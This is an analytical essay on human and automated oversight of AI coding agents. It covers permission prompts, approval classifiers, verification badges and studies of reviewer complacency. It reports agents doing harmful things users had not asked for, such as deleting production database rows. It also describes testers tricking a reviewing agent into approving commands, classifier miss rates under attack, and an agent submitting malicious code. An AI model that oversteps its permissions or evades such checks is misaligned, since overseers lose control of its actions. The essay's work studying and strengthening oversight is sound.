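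Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret than its experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many are clicking by reflex, but it also says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may look harder at a plan because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which is one reason to consider redesigning what people are asked to approve. But they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way to write the program, so the higher rejection rate isn't evidence that reviewing plans catches more dangerous actions.

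Many users have already stopped reviewing most commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Comparing an automated check only with an attentive reviewer therefore overlooks the many people who would otherwise have no check at all.

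Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. It used a model to grade the harm in each session. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions using the classifier.

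These users were working on their own projects, unlike the participants in the experiment. But they chose which mode to use, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The monitoring may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons, which would distort a comparison of only flagged sessions. The difference supports the experiment's finding, but it's unclear how much of that difference the classifier caused.

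### Removing the prompt or marking it

In all of these comparisons, the classifier decided instead of a person. Nobody saw a request with "classifier passed" beside it, so none of the comparisons tests a badge directly.

OpenAI has made a similar change in Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether an action may go beyond the limits of a sandbox, the restricted environment where the coding agent works. In the paper's illustration, the coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which need approval. The second agent approves 713 and rejects seven. The coding agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asks the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have seen all 720 requests.

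A person who sees three requests, all for actions that a reviewer has already rejected, is less likely to be tired of answering than a person who sees 720 requests with green marks. Real problems should also be much more common among the three. Putting badges on the 720 requests would not reduce the number of interruptions. It would save effort only if people read each request faster, and critics of badges worry about fast reading. Much of the evidence for letting a check take over therefore supports removing routine prompts, which is a different proposal from adding badges to them.

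Removing a prompt lets any out-of-scope error go ahead unreviewed. In the example above, this sets the reviewer's catch rate to zero. If out-of-scope errors are 1% of all actions, 12 bad actions in every 1,000 go ahead, as many as with a careful reviewer and no check. At 2%, 22 go ahead, compared with 16 for the careful reviewer. But a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through about 26 at 1% and 35 at 2%, so removing the prompts would be better than relying on that reviewer in either case.

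These checks do better on some tests than on others. OpenAI's reviewing agent stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which the coding agent went further than the user wanted, similar to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's classifier did worse on real cases, missing 17% of the actions in which Claude had overstepped. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports that the classifier misses considerably more when requests leave the intended target or the extent of the possible damage unclear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that automated approvers that judge only the text of a command often miss harm in the code that the command runs.

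A check also has to let ordinary work through, or people will switch it off. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees. A quick first stage flagged 8.5%, and a slower second stage then cleared most of those. But the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions; the first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the real cases. A company that wants fewer interruptions may have to accept more missed dangers, and a person reading the badge couldn't tell which the company had chosen.

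Developers can extend these checks to catch more. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use.

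This kind of improvement helps the totals in the worked example most. It let the check use facts that it previously couldn't. A company could also give the policy check access to the engineering calendar, so that it might flag the deletion of backups on the day before a migration. But somebody would first have to realise that the calendar mattered, and the next unwise deletion might depend on a fact that nobody had thought to give the check.

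Neither company claims that a check can replace careful people. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewing agent into approving commands it should have stopped. They also warn that the agent isn't designed to catch a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It says that handing approval to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully.

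The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the damage a missed command can do. A company can usually restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recover deleted backups this way.

### When the reviewer is another AI

If people miss so much, a company might give the whole review to AI, with one program checking permissions and a language model deciding whether the action is wise. This would avoid mistakes made because reviewers are tired, but the model might still defer too much, because language models can also accept a reassuring report without checking it.

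Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on models that look for security flaws in code. They gave each model a function with notes from a program that had analysed it. Some notes were true, while others wrongly marked a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. Because only the notes changed, this is closer to a direct test of a badge than the coding-agent studies are, although the reviewer was a machine.

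One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. On functions that programmers had already fixed, its accuracy rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false warnings, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the seven other models Liu and Gao tested, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any model they tested.

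The researchers suggest that the model looks for the problem a warning describes but looks elsewhere when given an assurance. They then asked deepseek-chat only to check the claims. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings, so it could usually spot a false assurance when checking was its only task. The size of the effect varied. On a fresh set of 300 pairs of functions, the drop for deepseek-chat was only six points, which could have been chance.

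On that fresh set, the model's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% when it checked each claim separately and was then shown which claims the code contradicted. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. Telling a model in the main task to treat the assurances as unproven had looked even better at first, but most of the benefit disappeared on new examples.

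*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, in which four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model could then consult an analysis tool that returned a false finding. The weakest model gave up 83% of its correct answers, and the strongest gave up one of its 13 (about 8%). When a sentence attributed the same false finding to a radiologist, the strongest model gave up ten of the 13.

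That might mean an AI reviewer would defer more to a colleague's sign-off than to "tests passed". But the model received the tool's finding only if it called the tool, while the radiologist's statement appeared in the conversation regardless. Either the source of the information or the way it arrived could explain the difference. There were also too few cases for the exact percentages to mean much.

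Both studies used false claims that the model could have checked against the code or image it was given. Like the flight monitor's wrong instructions, the studies therefore provide more evidence about commission errors than about out-of-scope errors. They do weaken the assumption that a second AI reviewer would judge independently after reading the first one's verdict. Anthropic's classifier partly avoids this problem, because a line reading "all tests passed" in the agent's results would never reach it.

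Human review sometimes works when it matters, too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and a human maintainer refused it. A single case can't show how often people catch malicious code. But the maintainer was protecting a project they knew, while Anthropic's testers were paid to work on code that wasn't theirs, so the testers' average catch rate could badly underestimate what a reviewer like the maintainer contributes.

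## The case that labels change people very little

A badge can make reviewers careless, or free them to focus on harder questions, only if they take notice of it. After a few hundred approval screens, a reviewer may no longer see the badge. Another may see it but give it no weight, assuming every vendor adds one. A third may correctly read it as evidence that the old backups have expired, but not as evidence about tomorrow's migration.

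If reviewers mostly react in these ways, the worry about badges is largely misplaced. In the earlier worked example, the check lost most of its benefit because the reviewer became less careful. With out-of-scope errors at 1% of actions, a reviewer who stayed as careful as before would have let through 4.8 bad actions in every 1,000 instead of 10.8.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of certification labels on AI products, in which researchers ask members of the public how much they trust a system and whether they would use it. These labels resemble verification badges, but they describe a whole system to customers instead of a single action to reviewers.

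### A proof that left trust where it was

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) is the study that fits this view best. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. For 128 of them, the adviser was human. The other 392 had FinBot, a robo-advisor (a program that chooses and manages investments). About a third of the FinBot group read nothing about its quality. Another third read that TÜV, a German agency known for inspecting cars, had certified it. The rest read that it was "mathematically verified", with a formal proof that it worked correctly.

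The researchers expected trust to rise with each level of assurance. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.16 for the unlabelled FinBot, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one, differences that chance could easily explain. Ratings of mistrust and dependability didn't differ either. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, the verification label is unlikely to have raised trust by more than about 0.1 points.

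The median investment was €50,000 without a label, €50,000 with the certificate and €65,000 with the proof. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = .538, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up more than half the time if the labels did nothing). The averages were closer together, at €51,673, €54,454 and €56,020. By a rough calculation, the proof's true effect on the average investment could be anywhere from a €3,000 decrease to a €12,000 increase.

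People tend to type round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so in data like these a few people choosing the higher number can move the median a long way. A slightly larger share of the verified group also invested nothing (7.5% against 5.4%). The paper's title asks whether verification is irrelevant for trust "yet decisive for investment behavior". "Decisive" is much too strong, even in a question. The question in the discussion section goes further: why did the labels affect behaviour but not trust? The study hadn't established that they affected behaviour.

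The labels did change one thing, people's sense of understanding the system, which rose from 2.95 out of five without a label to 3.30 with the proof, although nobody had shown them how FinBot worked. Critics of badges could reasonably worry about this, since a reviewer who feels they understand an action has less reason to open it. In this study, though, the feeling correlated only weakly (0.17) with how much people invested.

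The same people did change their minds about the adviser when given a stronger reason. Half of them later read that it had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. The two groups' trust then differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap, even though the text partly credited or blamed the market. A reviewer might similarly judge an agent by its recent results and barely notice the badge.

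The inheritance was imaginary, so nobody stood to lose anything. Tausch and colleagues also couldn't tell whether people had considered the label and dismissed it or had never taken it in. The difference matters for badges because a reviewer who overlooks one will also miss any useful information it carries.

### Who issued the label

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues had already found much the same in *In seal we trust?* (2024), an online study they preregistered, fixing their plan before collecting data. Seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants understood seals for formal verification the least, though they wanted verification the most. Magdalena Wischnewski worked on both this study and the FinBot one, so the two aren't fully independent.

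A label can therefore matter to some people even when the average shows little change. Reviewers inside a company may well be among them, because the policy check often comes from their own security team.

People also seem to distinguish between kinds of certificate. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found in *How to Certify AI* that certificates companies award themselves had a negligible effect on perceived trustworthiness. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application more than one for the process that produced it. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant wanted a central body to issue labels so that companies couldn't invent their own. Another distinguished trust in AI generally from trust in a label as a guide to a model's performance.

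Reviewers would ideally treat the word "verified" in roughly the same way, by asking who did the verifying and what they looked at. But an engineer with forty requests in the queue has less time to be discerning than people who sit down to talk about labels.

The exact wording may matter less than the issuer. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read about driver-assistance systems described with one of those two words. Both groups judged specific driving scenarios the same way. The "trustworthy" group rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but these were two of 13 comparisons, so chance could easily account for one of them. Because every participant saw one of the two words, the study can't show whether either is better than no label.

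Labels that warn people, the opposite of a badge, have had small effects too. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three increasingly explicit warnings. Disclosing that the chatbot was an AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. Warning that it was sycophantic lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. If people barely discount advice after such a warning, a verification badge may not change their behavior much either. Still, reassurance could have more effect than a warning, because it gives people a reason to check less.

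### Studies in which labels raised trust

Other researchers have found sizeable effects. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate, and rated both again as if the systems had earned it. Trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

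The survey had no control group, so everyone saw the label before giving a second rating. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked people whether they would be more likely to accept a labelled AI's decisions. Anyone who had just said yes had a reason to give a higher second rating.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with proper comparison groups. In two of them, volunteers recruited mainly through social media imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with MyJob, a fictional AI. In one, with 128 people, a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised ratings of MyJob's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use it by 1.10. In the other, with 232 people, the same label raised competence ratings by 2.06 points, and a version that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised them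 by 2.63.

Two points out of seven is a very large effect for a logo and a paragraph of text. The effect also more than doubled between two nearly identical experiments, which is odd, and de Almeida and colleagues didn't check whether participants had noticed or understood the label. Part of the explanation may be that participants were asked whether the system was trustworthy just after reading that experts had found it trustworthy.

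The third experiment is the best evidence that labels matter. Among 846 adults recruited to resemble the British population, the detailed label raised competence ratings by 0.77 points and intention to use by 0.55. The comparison group read that some AI systems had earned a certificate and that this one had not, so the 0.77 combines any benefit of having a certificate with any penalty for lacking one.

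People seem to penalise an unlabelled system when they also see a labelled one. Everyone in this experiment rated two systems. People who saw one with a label and one without rated the unlabelled system's competence 0.30 points lower than people who saw no labels. Similarly, if most requests on an approval screen carry a green mark, reviewers may look harder at the few that don't. That would be a useful effect of badges, and researchers who examined only the marked requests would miss it.

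### Do labels help only systems that people half doubt?

Research on website security seals has also produced mixed results. One proposed explanation, from a 2020 study by Adam and colleagues, is that a seal raises trust in a site that people doubt, up to a "trust tipping point" beyond which it adds nothing. Wischnewski and colleagues used this idea to explain why their AI seals had no general effect. If the same applies to verification badges, they would influence reviewers most when the agent is new or has a poor record, and hardly at all once reviewers trust it.

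To test this, the table shows the results on a common scale from 0 to 100, ordered by how much people trusted each system without a label. MyMusic is a fictional music recommender from the third *Beyond Black Boxes* experiment. The starting points for MyJob and MyMusic are estimates from the reported averages, and their figures refer to competence.

| System | Trust without label | Change with label |
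|---|---|---|
| High-stakes systems, Swiss survey | 49 | +9.1 |
| MyJob (hiring) | 52 | +13.5 |
| FinBot, certified | 54 | −2.5 |
| FinBot, verified | 54 | −3.0 |
| MyMusic (music) | 57 | +12.8 |
| Low-stakes systems, Swiss survey | 67 | +6.6 |

The changes don't shrink as one reads down the table, as they should if the tipping point were real. FinBot is the hardest case to explain. People trusted it about as much as MyJob and MyMusic, so its labels had plenty of room to help, but they had no effect. The tipping point would have to be below 54 for FinBot and above 67 for the Swiss systems. The researchers used different questions, so the starting points are only roughly comparable, but a threshold that varies that much between studies isn't much use for prediction.

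In the Swiss survey, the label closed about the same share of the remaining distance to 100 for high-stakes systems (18%) as for low-stakes ones (20%). Trust rose by more points for the systems that people trusted less, which seems to support the idea when the survey is taken by itself, but someone who starts at 67 has less room to go up. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, people thought the high-stakes systems less competent than the low-stakes ones, and the label helped both about equally.

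The text around the labels may be a better explanation. People who saw the certified FinBot also read that certification did not ensure it worked correctly, and people who saw the verified one read that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. The *Beyond Black Boxes* participants read no such caveat. Perhaps FinBot's labels failed to raise trust because people read this text carefully and discounted the labels. That's a guess, since neither team varied the caveat. If it's right, it would suggest that honestly stating what a check covers keeps people's trust in proportion, although reviewers may still misread what a shorter mark covers.

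### A tutor's name on AI-made study notes

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a label that people saw repeatedly while doing real work. In 2024/25, students in the macroeconomics half of a first-year course at a UK business school received podcasts, question-and-answer sheets and study guides that Google's NotebookLM had generated from the course documents. A teaching assistant they knew from tutorials checked and corrected everything before releasing it with the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

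In Dang and Nguyen's study, interviews and feedback from 36 students suggested that the label gave students a reason to engage with the material and that they still scrutinized it. One student said the verification "made me more critical, not less", because they no longer had to ask whether the material was right and could ask deeper questions. Another didn't trust AI but did trust the teaching assistant, which fits the finding that seals work on people who trust the issuer.

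Some of the other quotations fit this summary less well. One student had been "half-listening, waiting for a mistake", and relaxed after learning about the check. Another was glad to concentrate on understanding "rather than fact-checking". These students apparently did check less, which counts against the idea that labels don't change people's habits. Checking less was reasonable, because a competent person had already checked for them, and it's what advocates of handing over part of a review hope for.

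The thirty-six interviews are weak evidence for either reading. They were brief and informal, and took place after the exam. A research assistant took notes instead of recording them, and chose students for variety rather than at random. Dang and Nguyen had predicted the answer they found, and they say the interviews support no finding on their own. People are also poor at judging how carefully they check, so a student who sincerely reports staying critical may still have missed an error.

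The exam results are more striking but don't isolate the label's effect. The average mark in the macroeconomics half rose by 0.73 out of 50 from the previous year, while the average in the microeconomics half, which had no new materials, fell by 1.61. Macroeconomics therefore gained 2.34 marks relative to microeconomics, mostly because microeconomics marks fell. The share of macroeconomics marks below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, was 24.7 percentage points lower than the microeconomics trend would have predicted. Students may have contributed to this gap by moving revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics.

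Even if the whole gain is real, the label may not have caused it. The students also got podcasts, practice questions and notes that a tutor had corrected, any of which could have raised marks, and no group received the same notes without the label. Dang and Nguyen propose an experiment that randomizes the label and keeps the content fixed. They also point out that a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become lax.

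### Trust scores and missed faults

These studies mostly measure users' trust rather than how carefully reviewers check, which is the biggest problem for the view that labels do little. None of the FinBot investors had to find a mistake in FinBot's portfolio, and the MyJob applicants could not check whether MyJob had judged them fairly. A label could leave trust unchanged and still make a reviewer stop looking, much as Skitka's students underrated their monitor and still failed to check it. A label that raises trust by a whole point may also change nothing for a reviewer who was never going to open the schedule.

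*Certified But Imperfect* comes closer to a reviewer's situation. In that study, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to a consultancy's summary, a certificate raised trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance scores from 3.87 to 3.67. Once people had used the system, both effects faded and its actual reliability mattered most.

This is encouraging if reviewers soon find out when an agent has made a mistake. It's less encouraging in the backup example, because the engineer would learn that deleting the backups was unwise only when the migration failed. The certificate also helped people follow correct advice more often, particularly from an unreliable system. But the reviewer's job is to stop the bad action, and a trust score doesn't measure how often they do. To measure that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same faulty item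 with and without a mark and count how many catch the fault.

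## Do reviewers catch fewer errors when an item is marked as checked?

Reviewers probably do catch fewer errors when an item is marked as checked, but the evidence is thin, and most of it comes from tasks other than approving an AI agent's actions. Some experiments compared people who inspected items that a machine or a colleague had apparently already checked with people who worked alone. These experiments can test whether an earlier check makes people miss more errors, but the items were circuit boards or simulated X-rays. In another experiment, programmers reviewed an AI agent's code after it had passed its tests. This task is much closer to approving an agent's actions, but every programmer saw the test results, so we can't tell what they would have caught without them.

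### Circuit boards that a robot had inspected

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 believed that an industrial robot had inspected the boards first, and they saw red marks, actually chosen by the researchers, around the defects it had supposedly found. For these students, an unmarked board was much like an action with a badge, because a machine had apparently checked it and found nothing wrong.

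Everyone saw the same 320 pictures in about 90 minutes. The pictures contained 96 defects and were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how long people searched and how much of each board they uncovered. Panda's marks covered every defect in the first three-quarters of the session but left out five in the last quarter.

The students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, missing 15%, while the students working after Panda found 3.30, missing 34%. Yet the students with the robot didn't seem to search any less. Both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each board and took about 19 seconds per picture at the start and 11 seconds by the end. They also gave similar ratings of how hard they had worked and how responsible they felt.

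The researchers suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that it was wrong for the situation. If the same thing happens when people approve AI actions, a company that only timed its reviewers wouldn't notice that they were paying less attention.

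Panda caught every error until the last quarter, so the gap in errors caught by a second inspector could appear only then. The timing of the gap therefore doesn't show when attention might have slipped, whether after ten minutes or after an hour.

The sample is also too small to show how large the effect is. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be from about 0.1 to 1.8 defects out of five. The published p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but a two-sided test would give about .06, which just misses the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, so the people who signed up to work with a robot may already have differed from the others.

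Panda's marks also made the remaining defects rare. The students working alone had 24 defects to find in each quarter of 80 pictures. The students with the robot had none left to find in the first 240 pictures and five in the last 80. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and that alone might explain the gap, however the students felt about sharing the job. A reviewer working behind a good formal gate also has few errors left to find, so the result may still apply to approvals. But it doesn't show that the marks would have had any effect if the remaining defects had stayed common.

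The robot would still have helped in this experiment. It marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students kept those marks and found 3.3 of the other five, they ended up with about 98% of the defects, while the students working alone found about 80%. However, the robot was supposed to find the five defects it missed. When a fault is outside a check's scope, only the reviewer can catch it.

Panda's marks seem to have lowered reviewers' catch rate from 85% to 66%. If a badge had the same effect in the earlier worked example, with the same check and rate of findable faults, it would do net harm once out-of-scope errors exceeded about 1.2% of all actions. That threshold is almost the same as in the original example, where the catch rate fell from 60% to 10%. A reviewer who catches 85% of faults alone gains little from the check, so even a modest loss of care can cancel the benefit.

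### Checking after a colleague

Two later experiments found no such loss. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the second of two inspectors. In one experiment, the second inspectors knew only that someone else had looked at the images first. In the other, they also saw marks supposedly made by a very reliable colleague. These marks stopped in the last quarter, leaving nine targets unmarked.

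The table compares these results with the circuit board results. The figures for the experiment without marks are averages over the whole session, and the others cover only the defects or targets left unmarked in the last quarter.

| What the second inspector saw | Found by people working alone | Found by second inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| A robot's marks on circuit boards | 4.23 of 5 (85%) | 3.30 of 5 (66%) |
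| No marks, only news of a first inspection | 3.58 of 9 (40%) | 4.10 of 9 (46%) |
| A colleague's marks on simulated X-rays | 3.21 of 9 (36%) | 3.05 of 9 (34%) |

Neither X-ray difference was significant. Just knowing that someone had already looked didn't make people careless, which is mildly reassuring about badges. But a badge also shows the result of the earlier check, so the experiment with visible marks is the better comparison.

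That experiment had only 19 people in each group. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the true effect of seeing a colleague's marks could be anywhere from an 18-percentage-point drop in the detection rate to a 15-point rise. The circuit-board study found a 19-point drop, also with a wide margin of error, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The colleague's failure was also easier to notice than the robot's, because the colleague stopped marking anything in the last quarter, while the robot, Panda, still marked most of the defects. The second inspectors then searched slightly more of each image, and Cymek thinks they were probably reacting to the missing marks. A badge that misses one kind of error is more like Panda, because it is still right about everything else and the reviewer has no hint that something is missing.

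Second inspectors who saw the marks did raise fewer false alarms, averaging 0.42 compared with 1.58 for people working alone. They may have wanted stronger evidence before marking anything their colleague had left unmarked. For a reviewer of AI actions, that would mean fewer needless rejections, but the reviewer might also let a doubtful deletion through because the check had not flagged it.

People seem more likely to check less carefully when they are busy. Cymek describes two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable colleague's ratings checked much less than people working alone and missed more faults. Checking did not drop among those who couldn't see the ratings. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency arises mainly when tasks compete for attention, though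 the circuit-board students had only one task and still missed more faults.

Reviewers also seem to be less careful when the first check is more reliable. In a study of proofreading, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. A company that improves its policy check might therefore make its reviewers less careful.

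In an earlier study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had participants monitor an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or at the same time as a partner. People with a partner cross-checked the system less and found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

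The drop disappeared when people with partners expected feedback on their individual performance. Promising feedback wouldn't reduce anyone's workload, so this suggests that loafing caused the drop. It also makes loafing a more plausible reason why Skitka's pairs of students did little better than students flying alone. The finding is more relevant to requiring two people to approve an action than to badges, because no machine had approved anything.

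A second check can still be worthwhile even if people put less effort into it. In Cymek's X-ray experiment with visible marks, a first and a second inspector together found 6.06 of the nine targets in the last quarter, compared with 3.21 for someone working alone.

### Code that had passed its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues studied a more familiar situation, in which programmers saw an AI agent's work alongside a real test result. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the tests fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that the tests didn't detect. The programmers couldn't submit their work until the tests passed.

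The programmers were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. The hidden defects were therefore out-of-scope errors, and the programmers had good reason to expect some. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate how much a customer owed, but it ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

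The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had usable results. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Very few of those misses came from reviewers who saw a green mark and stopped looking. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required tests. The researchers traced how far each person got, and the misses break down as follows.

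| How the programmer missed the defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

More than half of the misses came from general checks that were unlikely to reveal the defect. Some programmers asked the agent to check its own code. As with the circuit boards, people missed errors more because looking didn't help them than because they stopped looking. Measuring only whether reviewers check less could therefore leave out much of what goes wrong.

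The passed tests may still have led people to settle for general checks. One participant said of the supplied examples and the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a requirement about capital letters, tested that requirement and found that the code failed.

But no group worked without the tests, so the study can't show whether the pass mark made programmers miss more defects. Without that mark, they might have read the code more closely and fixed more than 28 defects, or spent their time looking for basic errors and fixed fewer.

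Skill and task difficulty made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. The share fixed also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Someone who can't follow the code will probably miss the defect with or without a badge.

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Diagnosing and repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that longer reviews catch more defects.

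Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown everyone their results. They made extra checks about as often as before, but those checks were more likely to reveal the defect, and participants were better at recognising it when they saw it. Their confidence barely changed. Practice, rather than the feedback, could explain some of the improvement.

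A failed test may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a single success restored people's trust, but they call the evidence suggestive, since only six people had a correct task in between.

That explanation also doesn't obviously account for the drop to 9%. Programmers fixed about 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the failure only made them more careful for a while, they should have returned to about 39% once the effect wore off. Adjusting for task difficulty didn't remove the difference, but with six programmers, a few weaker ones could have produced much of it. The 50% fixed straight after a failure isn't far above 39% either.

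### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether experts correct a machine's mistakes as readily as a person's. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five answers to an exercise, which of them were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers and deserved 8, or one and deserved 2.

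When the suggested mark was too low, the teachers' own marks ended up 1.38 points from the fair one if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%, their headline figure. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

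A badge signals that an item is acceptable, so a wrongly reassuring badge is more like a mark that is too high. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think people defer to a machine's approval more than to a colleague's. But the estimate for the high marks was imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The teachers let more of the AI's harsh marks stand than of a colleague's, even though they rated the AI's ability lower, whether the mark was too low or too high. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the teachers' view that the harsh AI was competent, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings.

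The label in this experiment showed who had given the suggested mark, not whether anyone had checked it. Every teacher saw a suggested mark and its source, so there was no group comparable to reviewers without a badge. The experiment therefore couldn't isolate the effect of seeing any suggested mark at all, which may have influenced the teachers more than the source did. Even when the low mark came from a colleague and the correct answers were listed on the screen, the teachers' marks were still nearly half as far from the fair mark as the suggestion was.

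### Reviewers who say they look harder

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience. They asked how likely each person would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests, first if a human had written it and then if an AI had. The reported likelihood was lower for AI code in all eight kinds of change.

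The largest difference was for changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Fifty-two per cent said they were likely to accept such a change from a human, but only 20% from an AI. Tests can easily miss unintended changes, so caution is sensible here. For simple tidying, the figures were 86% and 74%. For security-sensitive code, fewer than one in ten would accept a change on passed tests alone, whether a human or an AI had written it.

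These differences are probably overestimates, so Rahman and colleagues treat them as upper bounds. The question about AI code always came second, which may have encouraged people to answer differently, and it asked about extra explanation from a human.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a companion paper by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, is apparently based on the same 239 people. Of these, 61% said they need more evidence before approving AI code, and only 15% said they handle complicated logic in AI code by trusting it if the tests pass. When asked what most often convinces them to approve a change, 41% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human code, compared with 24% for AI code. For AI code, the most common answer was being able to reason through the critical cases themselves.

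Respondents reported doing about three kinds of checking on average for both human and AI code. For AI code, they said they run or inspect the tests more often and ask for clarification less often, perhaps because the person who submitted the code can't always explain it.

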